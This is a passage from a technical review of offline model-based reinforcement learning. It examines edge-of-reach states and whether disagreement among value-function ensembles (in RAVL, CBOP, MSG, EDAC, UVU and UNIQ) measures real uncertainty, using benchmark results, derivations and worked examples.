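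$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \pi(s')) \qquad \text{for every member } n$$

If ten estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest is on average about $1.54\sigma$ below the mean. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes disagreement among the value functions. RAVL uses ten value functions for every robot task except hopper medium-expert, where it uses 30. It also adds the EDAC diversity loss, which CBOP uses too.

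In the plane, the variance of the value ensemble was much higher at edge-of-reach states than at states within reach. RAVL's policy learned almost as well as the one with corrected values. The variance can identify edge-of-reach states because no training target makes the ensemble's members agree there.

In the chain from A to D, suppose three value functions start with estimates of 0, 10 and 30 at D. All three train towards a target that uses the minimum, 0, so they converge to 1 at C, 1.9 at B and 2.7 at A. They still disagree about D, but they agree exactly on values for A, B and C that are much too low. RAVL can therefore prevent value estimates from exploding without finding the correct values.

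Averaged over the nine tasks in the table, RAVL scored 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics, while the comparison method fell from 96.7 to 38.5. However, Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of RAVL's diversity loss for the true dynamics, so RAVL's robustness still depended on choosing a suitable setting.

With learned models, RAVL performs about as well as its rivals. Its average score, including the three random logs, is 77.3, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which uses the same kind of value ensemble without a model. EDAC penalises actions that differ from the logged ones. RAVL's rollouts provide training data for the learned policy's own actions, so its penalty falls mainly on states reached only at the end of rollouts. The freedom to choose unlogged actions helped on halfcheetah's medium log, where RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9, but EDAC scored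 higher on hopper's medium log, 101.6 to 90.6.

Sims and colleagues suggest that earlier penalties work largely by accident, because models tend to be uncertain far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. On three logs, they found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and RAVL's value variance. Even at the highest correlation, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so MOPO's penalty probably does more than guard against edge-of-reach states.

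### Missing computation and missing data

If every model in an ensemble were perfect, the models would never disagree. The value of an edge-of-reach state would still be undetermined, and neither longer training nor more rollouts of the same length would determine it. Value uncertainty can therefore persist after convergence even when the agent has a perfect model of the environment.

Uncertainty about D is of a different kind from uncertainty about U, whose reward only new data could reveal. An agent with the true dynamics could work out D's value by running a long enough rollout from D.

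| | U | D, with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | A fact about the environment | A calculation |
| More rollouts of the same length | No help | No help |
| Longer rollouts in the same model | No help | Determine the value |

With a learned model, a state can have both problems, and longer rollouts would then supply only the missing calculation.

In CBOP, every state that occurs only in rollouts is in the same position as D. A perfect model would remove MOPO's penalty but not necessarily CBOP's, because CBOP's penalty includes value disagreement, the $A$ part of the variance. This supports Jeong and colleagues' claim that CBOP needs some caution about values.

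### When the problem disappears

If rollouts in the chain last three steps instead of two, D receives updates, but the next state, E, becomes edge-of-reach. The edge moves outwards, and its influence on the starting states shrinks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the error formula to rollouts of length $H$:

$$\text{error at the start} \le \sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j + \gamma^H\epsilon$$

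Here $\delta_j$ bounds the error that each update adds by not matching its target exactly, and $\epsilon$ is the error at the last state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on $\epsilon$ is 0.95 for a rollout of 5 steps, 0.61 for 50 and less than 0.01 for 500. Values at states just before the last one still contain almost all of this error, so long rollouts mainly reduce it at the states where they begin.

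The edge disappears if every rollout continues until the task ends, because the value after the end is zero by definition. It also disappears if the starting states include everywhere the rollouts can go, so the problem should be smaller with logs that have broad coverage. The hopper results are consistent with this. With the true dynamics, the score fell by 31% on the varied medium-replay log and by 84% on the medium log. But Walker2d's medium-replay score fell by 91%, so a varied log is not a reliable safeguard.

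Results from V-D4RL, a benchmark in which the agent sees images, suggest the same thing but are noisy. Sims and colleagues added RAVL's value ensemble to an existing method and kept that method's model-uncertainty penalty. On the walking task, the score rose from 34.1 to 48.6 with the medium log but fell from 56.5 to 49.3 with the more varied mixed log. Standard deviations across runs were as high as 20 points.

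Whether further simulated steps correct an untrained value also depends on how the algorithm uses them. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, studied a related failure in agents that act while they learn. In their example, the agent moves around a grid whose border it cannot enter, but an imperfect model predicts that it can. Real experience never corrects the values of the border states, and these values distort the values of real states.

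An algorithm that updates every state along a simulated path may eventually correct the border values, because the model can also predict steps from the border back into the grid. Methods such as value expansion do not update the border values, because they use the path only to compute a longer target for the real starting state. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided the problem by running a model backwards from real states, so that targets used only the values of states the agent had visited. The false border states came from model error, but edge-of-reach states can arise even with a perfect model.

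### Later evidence

Later work supports the link between short rollouts and overestimation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* removed the uncertainty penalty and found that value estimates became far too high when rollouts were cut short, but not when they ran for hundreds of steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off in value expansion, where short rollouts accumulate bias from repeated bootstrapping and long ones accumulate model error.

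*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the edge-of-reach finding as one reason to run rollouts for the full 1,000 steps of an episode. Its model predicts the result of several actions at once, so it takes its own predictions as input less often and accumulates less error. The method averaged 87.6 on twelve D4RL tasks with full-length rollouts and an uncertainty penalty.

Ordinary models did not benefit in the same way. When Lin and colleagues ran MOPO with full-length rollouts, its average score fell from 70.3 to 36.5. Its score rose from 62.8 to 104.2 on hopper's medium log, where short rollouts had failed with the true dynamics, and fell from 73.0 to −1.0 on halfcheetah's medium log, where they had done little harm. Walker2d's medium log doesn't fit this pattern, because short rollouts failed there with the true dynamics, yet full-length rollouts in the learned model cut MOPO's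 score from 84.1 to 27.0.

None of these results contradicts Sims and colleagues, but all of them come from learned models, so they do not repeat the test with perfect dynamics. The success of ADM-v2 is also only indirect support, because Lin and colleagues attribute the benefit of full-length rollouts partly to better exploration, and they changed the model and the penalty as well as the rollout length.

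## What disagreement between trained value functions measures

The three value functions in the chain from A to D keep their initial estimates of 0, 10 and 30 for D however long they train. Those estimates came from random starting weights. Other weights could have given 14, 15 and 16, and we would know just as little about D. An ensemble can therefore keep disagreeing about an unfamiliar state, but the size of the disagreement is a poor guide to how much is unknown there.

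### Weights that keep their starting values

Young works out exactly a simple case in which a prediction is a weighted sum of an input's features and there are more weights than training examples. Here, gradient descent fits the training data perfectly, but it moves the weights only in directions that affect the predictions for the training inputs. The weights keep their starting values in all other directions.

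Suppose each ensemble member is a linear model with two weights, trained on one example with input (1, 0) and label 3. Training sets the first weight to 3 and never changes the second, because the second feature is zero. For a new input (1, 2), each member predicts 3 plus twice its own second starting weight. The standard deviation of the predictions is therefore twice that of the starting weights, so it is 0.2 if theirs is 0.1 and 2 if theirs is 1.

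The general formula for the ensemble's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[f(x_\star)\right] = \alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$$

Here $x_\star$ is the feature vector of the new input and $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The matrix $P_N$ removes the part of $x_\star$ that is a combination of training inputs. The training data cannot help to predict the remaining part, whose squared length is $\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$. In the example, the remaining part is (0, 2), so its squared length is 4.

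To compare this with real ignorance, Young supposes that the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The correct variance given the data is then $\tau^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Young tested the formula on ensembles of 256 members, with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Across starting scales spanning 2.5 orders of magnitude, the median error was 1.9%. The ensemble's variance matched the correct one only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

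Both variances contain the same factor $\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$, so the ensemble ranks inputs correctly even when it gets the scale wrong. CBOP multiplies its standard deviation by $\psi$, and a suitable $\psi$ could correct a constant error in scale. But the correct ranking depends on the true weights varying equally in every direction. If one feature matters far more in the environment than another, an ensemble that starts with equal variation in both can get the ranking wrong too.

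The formula does not include the training labels. In the example with S and U, raising model B's reward at U from 10 to 1,000 would multiply the real uncertainty by 100. The logged data would not change, so an ensemble trained on it would disagree about U as much as before.

The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls every weight towards zero, would slowly shrink the weights that the data does not affect. Long training would then remove this disagreement without any new data.

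### Training that brings every member to the same answer

Young's other theorem on ensembles describes the opposite outcome. It again uses the hidden coin flip $J$, and only labels at input 1 carry information about it. The networks now train on many datasets, each with its own coin. For each dataset, they receive the labels at input 0 and learn to predict the label at input 1. The labels at input 0 don't depend on the coin, so the best prediction is always a probability of one half. Networks that train well all make this prediction, so their disagreement disappears while the uncertainty about each coin stays the same.

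The theorem has three conditions. Exactly one prediction must minimise the average loss, and the networks must be able to represent it. Training must approach that prediction from almost any starting weights. The measure of disagreement must be bounded, continuous, and zero when all members agree.

In the experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on labels that, at input 1, matched the coin 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was therefore 0.368 nats throughout training. The ensemble's estimate was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly, half the members would have predicted 0.1 and the other half 0.9. This loss penalises both predictions because predicting 0.5 gives a lower loss on average.

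Young considers an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset to be closer to the first theorem than to the second. This applies to value functions trained only on the log, at states missing from the log. Value functions trained on transitions from several learned models are closer to the second theorem, because they would all converge to 4.5 for S. The value functions in one agent can therefore falsely agree at S and still reflect their starting values at U.

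### Shared and independent targets

Both theorems concern ordinary prediction, where the labels are fixed. Value functions are trained towards targets that contain value estimates, so it also matters which value functions supply those estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare shared targets, which CBOP and RAVL use, with independent targets, where each value function uses only its own estimate of the next state's value.

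Suppose that two value functions extrapolate values of 0 and 10 for U, and that the log also contains a state R that leads to S in one unrewarded step. The shared target uses the mean estimate minus one standard deviation.

| | U | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent targets, first value function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent targets, second value function | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
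| Shared target, first value function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared target, second value function | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a shared target, the two value functions agree at S even though neither has any data about U. With independent targets, their disagreement propagates back through S to R, as it does in the recursion for the variance of values. But the standard deviation of 4.5 is correct only because the extrapolated values happen to match the two models. If the extrapolated values had been 4 and 6, the standard deviation would have been 0.9.

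The cautious value at S is zero with either kind of target. With independent targets, it is a mean of 4.5 minus a standard deviation of 4.5. With a shared target, the estimates already include the caution. A shared target can therefore make a policy cautious while removing the information about where the uncertainty lies.

In a neural network, shared targets can even reverse the caution. Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse infinitely wide networks, which behave like Young's weighted sums, and a fixed policy. Let $C$ be a matrix that describes how training on the logged pairs changes the estimates at the next states with the policy's actions. Let $e_i$ be the part of member $i$'s starting estimates at those next states that training on the log does not remove. After many rounds of updates, the amounts subtracted from the mean estimate are

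$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\left[(Be_i)^2\right]} \qquad \text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\left[e_i^2\right]} \qquad B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$$

where squares and square roots apply to each entry separately. With independent targets, the errors of each member pass through $B$ first and the standard deviation comes last, so the penalty cannot be negative. With shared targets the order is reversed. Some entries of $B$ can be negative, because raising a network's estimate for one input can lower it for another.

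Suppose two inputs have standard deviations of 2 and 5, and the row of $B$ for the first input is (1, −0.8). The shared penalty for this input is $2 - 0.8\times5 = -2$, so the estimate, which is meant to be cautious, is 2 above the mean. With independent targets, the penalty is about 4.5 if the members' errors at the two inputs are uncorrelated, and 2 if they are perfectly correlated.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how easily a shared penalty can turn into a bonus by generating small random problems. States and actions were random vectors with 30 entries each, and each log held five episodes of five steps. They used linear value functions and a discount factor of 0.5. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the updates could diverge. In 221 of the runs, the penalty became a bonus for at least one input. Each log has 25 transitions for 60 weights, so starting values matter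 a great deal. The reversal therefore does not require a contrived example, but these simulations don't estimate how often it occurs on robot logs.

Their own method, MSG, trains the value functions with independent targets, then improves the policy using their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They tested it on D4RL's antmaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning from recordings of walks along other routes, and is rewarded only at the goal. The table compares MSG with CQL and IQL, two offline methods without an ensemble penalty.

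| Maze and log | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 value functions | MSG, 64 value functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions of MSG with shared targets failed completely on these mazes, whether they used 4 value functions or 64, even though their code differed from standard MSG's by only two lines. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less computation, but they were also unreliable on these mazes.

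The difference was smaller on the hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. With four value functions, a shared minimum did as well as MSG, while a shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single value function. With 64, the shared minimum did much worse than it had with four on 7 of the 12 logs, but MSG did not. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to the data, since the locomotion logs resemble recordings made for imitation, while the mazes require the agent to combine parts of different walks.

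These comparisons are good evidence that independent targets lead to better policies when a task depends on long chains of value estimates, but weaker evidence that the resulting disagreement accurately measures uncertainty. Most of MSG's maze results also relied on an extra term that lowers the values of unlogged actions, with a weight chosen separately for each task. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term necessary on some narrow logs, because an ensemble trained without examples of a bad action cannot predict how bad it is.

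### How far shared targets make value functions agree

Sheikh, Frisbee and Phielipp (2022), in *DNS*, directly observed disagreement collapse. They trained REDQ, an algorithm for agents that act while they learn, on halfcheetah, walker2d and a four-legged robot. REDQ has ten value functions, called critics, which all train towards a target based on the lowest estimate from a random subset of the critics. The critics began with distinct values, but after about fifteen training steps they were almost identical in nearly every run, and they were still close together at the end of training. Sheikh and colleagues conclude that longer training reduces the variance.

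This contradicts the idea that an ensemble stays diverse just because its members started differently. But the agent was collecting rewards in the states it visited, and those rewards gave the critics a basis for agreement. The evidence also consists of plots of the mean value with a band around it, and a spread too small to see beside large values could still affect a penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether the critics would also agree about states for which they had no data.

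In one offline experiment, however, shared targets did not remove disagreement about unlogged actions, to which no target applied directly. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained ten value functions on halfcheetah's medium log, using the lowest estimate as a shared target. They compared the values of actions from the behaviour policy with those of random actions in the same logged states. The standard deviation across the ten functions was higher for the random actions throughout training, so disagreement distinguished familiar actions from unfamiliar ones.

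The difference was sometimes too small to be useful. On hopper's medium log, this simple method needed 500 value functions to train stably. An and colleagues traced the difficulty to the slopes of the value functions, meaning how each estimate changes as the action moves away from the logged one. When the slopes point the same way, the value functions extrapolate in nearly the same way, and adding more of them helps little.

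They derive a limit on the disagreement for value functions that agree at the logged action and are linear near it, with slopes scaled to length 1. Suppose that the cosine similarity between any two slopes is at least $1-\epsilon$. There is then a direction in which the variance at distance $k$ from the logged action satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{1}{n_a}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\,\epsilon$$

where $n_a$ is the number of action dimensions and $N$ the number of value functions. The hopper has three motors. With ten value functions, a similarity of at least 0.99 and a distance of 0.5, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.027. A policy could move the action in that direction with almost no penalty.

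An and colleagues' method, EDAC, adds a diversity loss that pushes the slopes apart. Ideally they would raise the variance in the direction where it is smallest, but that takes a lot of computation. They instead maximise the total variance over all directions, which equals 1 minus the squared length of the average slope. If the slopes in the example spread out evenly, so that their average is zero, the standard deviation at distance 0.5 becomes 0.29 in every direction, about ten times the earlier limit. In principle, the total can also rise while the variance in one direction stays small. EDAC needs about a tenth as many value functions as the simple method. For hopper's medium log that would be about 50, the same number CBOP uses for the hopper.

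With evenly spread slopes, the variance is $k^2/n_a$, which depends only on the distance from the logged action. Part of the disagreement in an EDAC ensemble therefore measures this distance by design. Distance is a sensible proxy for ignorance when nearby actions have similar consequences. When they do not, the diversity loss produces the same disagreement for two equally distant actions, even if one has an easily predicted effect and the other might make the robot fall.

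### How a change of policy raises uncertainty upstream

Value uncertainty depends on more than distance from the log, because the value of a familiar action depends on what the policy does later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states. The log contains one complete walk along the chain, always with action $a$. The evaluated policy also takes $a$, except in the third state, where it takes an unlogged action $b$.

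Their method, UVU, starts from a fixed network $g$ with random weights. It invents a reward for each logged transition:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the evaluated policy takes in the next state. This reward makes $g$ the exact value function of the policy. A second network $u$ then learns from the invented rewards by ordinary Bellman updates. If the log covers everything the policy does, $u$ must recover $g$. If not, other solutions also fit, and the squared difference between $u$ and $g$ serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

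Suppose that each state and action has its own table entry, that $u$ and $g$ happen to start 2 apart for action $b$ in the third state, and that the discount factor is 0.7, as in the paper's illustration. After training, the differences are:

| State and action | Policy that always takes $a$ | Policy that takes $b$ in the third state |
|---|---|---|
| First state, $a$ | 0 | 0.98 |
| Second state, $a$ | 0 | 1.4 |
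| Third state, $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| Third state, $b$ | 2 | 2 |

Both columns use the same log, which contains action $a$ in the first two states. Changing one later action of the policy is enough to make the values of $a$ in those states uncertain. A novelty measure based only on the current state and action would not detect this. The value of the third state's logged action stays certain because that action leads to states where the policy follows the log.

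Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, half the expected squared difference between $u$ and $g$ equals the variance, over random starting weights, of an ensemble with independent targets. Their formula for that variance contains the logged states and actions, the policy's next actions, the discount factor and quantities fixed by the network's design, but no rewards. Young's formula for ordinary prediction likewise contains no labels, so the same objection about the size of the reward at U applies here.

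If the members in the table shared targets, they would still disagree about action $b$ in the third state, but they would agree in the second state because they would all receive the same target there. CBOP's value functions share their targets, so a later unlogged action cannot explain their disagreement at earlier logged pairs in this way.

Zanger and colleagues ran a practical test in a grid world where an agent has to reach a door of a given colour. The logged data came from an expert policy that failed systematically at some combinations of task and layout, such as doors in the north wall. To improve on the expert, a learned policy must depart from the logged behaviour in those cases. Before each episode, the agent could reject the tasks it was most uncertain about, and then had to attempt one of the others.

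| Basis for rejecting tasks | Return, smallest grid | Return, largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Novelty of the first state and action | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 value functions | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 value functions | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

This is the best evidence among these experiments that value disagreement can reflect real gaps in logged data. Most combinations of task and layout did occur in the data, so measuring how unfamiliar the starting state was did not help, and did worse than chance. The ensembles had to detect that the policy would later go outside the data. Their members also included fixed random functions, intended to preserve diversity. However, the returns are those of the best policy found during 100,000 training steps, so the test does not establish that disagreement was an equally good signal at the end of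 training.

### Low disagreement between models on inaccurate rollouts

Results on model disagreement apply directly to $B$, the part of CBOP's variance that comes from the models, and only indirectly to $A$. They are still a useful warning, because researchers have tested model disagreement more thoroughly than value disagreement, since errors in a model's predictions are easier to measure than errors in values.

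In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the world model used by Dreamer, an agent that learns from camera images. The model compresses images into an internal description, called a latent state, and its rollouts are sequences of predicted latent states. Berger and colleagues trained it on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. They started 50-step rollouts from the states where these networks disagreed least and most. To measure the error, they decoded the robot's position from each latent state and compared it with its position in the simulator after the same actions.

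In rollouts from familiar states, the error grew while disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level of the familiar ones, although the positions remained wrong. The model also predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's rollouts drift back to well-known regions of the latent space, whether or not the real robot would go there. They base this on visual evidence from two-dimensional projections, which they call qualitative. The measurements of error and disagreement do not depend on that explanation.

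If a rollout wrongly ends in a familiar state, the value functions could agree there as well. Both parts of CBOP's variance might then be small for a badly wrong prediction. This is an inference, since Berger and colleagues did not measure value disagreement. It also may not apply to models that predict joint positions and speeds directly, like those for D4RL. Berger and colleagues examined such a model of the halfcheetah, and its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, with high disagreement.

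Filos and colleagues use a related signal that needs only one model and one value function. They treat inconsistency between the two as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and Berger and colleagues include their method among those that assume latent uncertainty is reliable. If training converges to a value function that solves the model's Bellman equation exactly, one-step and ten-step targets have the same expected value, so the inconsistency is zero whether or not the model is right. In the example with S and U, a value function that solves model A exactly is consistent with it even if U really gives a reward of 10.

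### How well model disagreement ranks errors

Disagreement can also be high without indicating which predictions are worst. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared disagreement with prediction error for five models of the halfcheetah that shared a fixed image encoder but had different starting weights. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task. It was 0.027 when the actions were random, with a confidence interval that included zero. A second experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the task policy's behaviour.

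A correlation near zero means that the penalty could not separate the safer random actions from the rest. The models may still have disagreed strongly about every random action, in which case a penalty would keep a policy away from all of them.

The result also varies with the type of model. For two other designs, Vakalis found correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 on tests that combined familiar and unfamiliar conditions. These mixed tests are easier because disagreement only has to be higher in the unfamiliar cases to score well. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the first design, but the same formula made it slightly worse for the other two. Vakalis also cites Lu and colleagues, who found that the disagreement penalties in existing offline methods track true model error inconsistently.

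### When disagreement off the data cannot vanish

Against these failures stands a guarantee in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the method PLATO. It concerns an ensemble of models at one fixed input. Let $\sigma_t$ be the square root of their total variance at training step $t$, and choose a step $t_0$ from which to start counting. Let $\bar D$ be the total distance that the members' weights travel after $t_0$, combined across members as a root mean square. Finally, let $L$ limit how much a prediction can change per unit of weight movement. If $\sigma_{t_0} > L\bar D$, then at every later step

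$$\sigma_t \ge \sigma_{t_0} - L\bar D > 0$$

Each member's prediction can change by at most $L$ times the distance its weights move, so the disagreement can shrink by at most $L\bar D$. If $\sigma_{t_0}$ is 0.5, $L$ is 2 and $\bar D$ is 0.1, the disagreement can never fall below 0.3.

The inequality has no term for whether the input is familiar. Familiarity enters only through an argument about the condition. Training moves the weights to remove disagreement at familiar inputs, so it can vanish there. This movement is not aimed at unfamiliar inputs and removes less of the disagreement at them. The guarantee is also weak for large networks, where $L$ may be enormous. The condition is easier to meet near convergence because the weights have little left to move, but the theorem then adds little to the observation that predictions stop changing when the weights do. It cannot be used to predict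 how much disagreement will be left by that time.

The measurements cover 11 checkpoints from three training runs on hoppers with different ground friction. Disagreement on the training tasks fell by a factor of 7 to 8. On tasks outside the training range, it never fell below 11.5 times the final level on the training tasks, and it ended at 27.8 times that level. In another test, on 30 tasks in which a four-legged robot has to walk in different directions, disagreement was a better indicator of difficulty than distance from the centre of the training tasks. Its rank correlation with how far a conventionally trained agent fell short of an expert was 0.55, compared with −0.02 for distance.

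PLATO's result and Young's collapse theorem are compatible. In Young's experiment, the weights keep moving until the members agree, so the condition $\sigma_{t_0} > L\bar D$ fails at any step after which the disagreement vanishes. Young's networks also receive labels for the question they are uncertain about, averaged over many coins, whereas PLATO's models never train on the tasks outside their range.

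The inequality also holds for value functions, because the proof does not assume that the functions are models. Its condition is harder to meet early in value training, since each change of policy moves the targets and therefore the weights. The checkpoint measurements do not apply to value functions. An equivalent test would train one ensemble offline without a diversity loss and record its disagreement throughout training at a fixed set of unlogged states and actions. If the disagreement there levelled off well above its level on the log, it would be persistent. To test whether it also reflected ignorance, the experimenter would have to compare it with the actual value errors and repeat the training with starting weights of a different scale.

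## Whether the disagreement should be kept

Value disagreement can be useful even if it doesn't measure ignorance accurately. EDAC, MSG and RAVL all score well with penalties based on it. But some of the disagreement may come from unfinished computation or random starting weights, and that part is not worth preserving for its own sake. Whether to keep the disagreement depends on what would reduce it and how the agent uses it.

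### Four ways the disagreement can fall

Suppose that two value functions have settled at 0 and 9 for S because the first uses model A and the second uses model B. Suppose also that U actually gives a reward of 10, so S is worth 9. The disagreement can disappear from the training targets in four ways.

| Change | Estimates for S afterwards | Value of S in the target | What the agent learns about U |
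|---|---|---|---|
| Add a real visit to U to the log | 9 and 9 | 9 | Its reward |
| Train both value functions towards their average | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 | Nothing |
| Train both on transitions from both models | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 | Nothing |
| Put only the average in the target | 0 and 9 | 4.5 | Nothing |

Only visiting an unfamiliar state in the real environment removes ignorance of how the environment behaves there. Training on model-generated transitions can still be worthwhile if the value functions disagree because a calculation is unfinished. For example, if two value functions were both meant to solve model B, and one had reached an estimate of only 6 where the solution is 9, more rollouts from B would raise it to 9 without losing useful information. A plot of falling disagreement cannot show whether the disagreement came from an unfinished calculation or from ignorance of the environment.

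The last row removes the caution from the target and leaves the value functions unchanged. There is a good argument for this. If the logged action at S were worth 4, going to U would earn 4.5 on average, so an agent that cares only about average return should go. Caution therefore needs a justification other than average return.

Jeong and colleagues offer one. The mean of their posterior minimises the expected squared error, but it estimates the policy's value in the learned model. That value may be far above the real one once the policy has moved away from the logged behaviour, and bootstrapping spreads the overestimate. The average of 4.5 is a fair estimate only if A and B are equally likely and the policy did not choose U because its estimate was too high.

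### CBOP without its penalty

Jeong and colleagues tested whether CBOP needs caution by comparing it with a version that trains towards the weighted mean $\mu$ instead of $\mu - \psi\sigma$. This version is equivalent to STEVE, which Buckman and colleagues designed for agents that act while they learn. STEVE failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of the 18 D4RL tasks, and its value estimates diverged on the hopper's random log.

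Performance dropped most on hopper and walker2d, where it fell considerably on every type of log except full-replay. On halfcheetah, STEVE did about as well as CBOP on four of the six logs, and CBOP did better on the medium-expert and expert logs. Jeong and colleagues say that CBOP used only a small multiplier where the two methods tied. This fits three of the four tied logs, where the multipliers were 0.5, 0.5 and 2, but on the fourth, the random log, the multiplier was 3.

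The comparison is strong evidence that CBOP needs a penalty on the hopper and walker2d, but much weaker evidence that the penalty must include value disagreement. Setting $\psi$ to zero removes both $A$, the value part of the variance, and $B$, the model part, from the penalty. It also leaves both parts in the weights, so STEVE still gives a horizon more weight when the value functions agree there.

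Another experiment kept the penalty but replaced the adaptive weights with fixed ones. The fixed weights failed on walker2d at every setting Jeong and colleagues tried, and did much worse than CBOP on the medium-expert logs for all three robots. The variance therefore seems to matter in the weights as well as in the penalty, but this experiment doesn't separate $A$ from $B$ either.

### Adding disagreement to a method that works without it

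IQL avoids the problem of unlogged actions by never evaluating them during training. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values $Q(s,a)$ of the logged actions only, using a lopsided squared error. The error has weight $\tau$ if $Q(s,a)$ is above $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ otherwise. Suppose a state has two logged actions, equally common, worth 0 and 10. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ settles at their average, 5. With $\tau = 0.9$, it settles at 9, where the weighted differences are equal, since $0.9 \times (10-9) = 0.1 \times (9-0)$. With a high $\tau$, $V(s)$ therefore approximates the value of the best logged action.

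If the only logged action at S is worth 6, IQL learns a value of 6 for S and never evaluates U. Disagreement about U's value cannot affect IQL's targets, so IQL doesn't need to preserve that disagreement, but it also cannot learn that U might make S worth 9. Jeong and colleagues list IQL scores that average 76.9 across the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs, compared with 96.7 for CBOP. The two methods differ in many other ways, including CBOP's use of a model, so this gap only roughly indicates how much avoiding unlogged actions lowers scores.

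Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, adds disagreement back to IQL. UNIQ trains an ensemble of state-value functions and divides their standard deviation by a scale taken from held-out data:

$$u(s) = \frac{\sigma_V(s)}{\hat q}$$

UNIQ sets aside 20% of the log, computes the absolute Bellman error of the average value function on each held-out transition, and sets $\hat q$ to a high quantile of these errors. If $u(s)$ is large, UNIQ lowers $\tau$ at that state, which moves the state's value from that of the best logged action towards that of the average one. UNIQ also subtracts $\kappa\sigma_V$ from the next state's value in each target.

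UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL tasks, compared with a published average of 81.6 for IQL. It improved on IQL in all nine, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. Upadhyay doesn't compare UNIQ with CBOP. CBOP's published scores on the same tasks average 96.7, but it needs much more computation than UNIQ.

A separate test varied $\kappa$, using the same value for all four tasks in the test:

| $\kappa$ | Average score | Hopper medium-replay |
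|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 45.3 | 16.7 |

The best single setting was $\kappa = 0$, which doesn't subtract the disagreement. Choosing $\kappa$ separately for each task raised the average only to 59.4, and $\kappa$ was still zero on hopper medium-replay. Adjusting $\tau$ to the disagreement seemed more useful, because fixing $\tau$ at one value lowered the average to 49.1. Using the standard deviation without dividing it by $\hat q$ lowered the average to 45.2.

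These differences come from one training run per setting, and the results are inconsistent. Two sets of runs, both described as using $\kappa = 0$, differ by 7.8 points on walker2d's medium log. The full method scored 59.3 on hopper medium-replay in this test but 101.6 in the main results. The test gives reason to doubt that subtracting more disagreement always helps, but it does not establish how much to subtract.

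The calibration is also limited because the held-out transitions come from the log, so $\hat q$ describes errors only at logged states. Even there, a small Bellman error is poor evidence of an accurate value. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor that adapts to the environment, not as a guarantee for each state. It makes disagreement comparable between tasks with large and small rewards, but it cannot correct an ensemble whose members falsely agree about an unfamiliar state.

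### Using disagreement after training

Disagreement can also be useful after training, when the agent has to choose between actions. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies separately on the same log. One is an ordinary reinforcement learning policy with ten value functions, called TD3-N, and the other imitates the logged actions. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the agent uses the first policy's action $a_{RL}$ only if

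$$Q_{\text{med}}(s, a_{RL}) - f\,\sigma_Q(s, a_{RL}) \ge Q_{\text{med}}(s, a_{BC})$$

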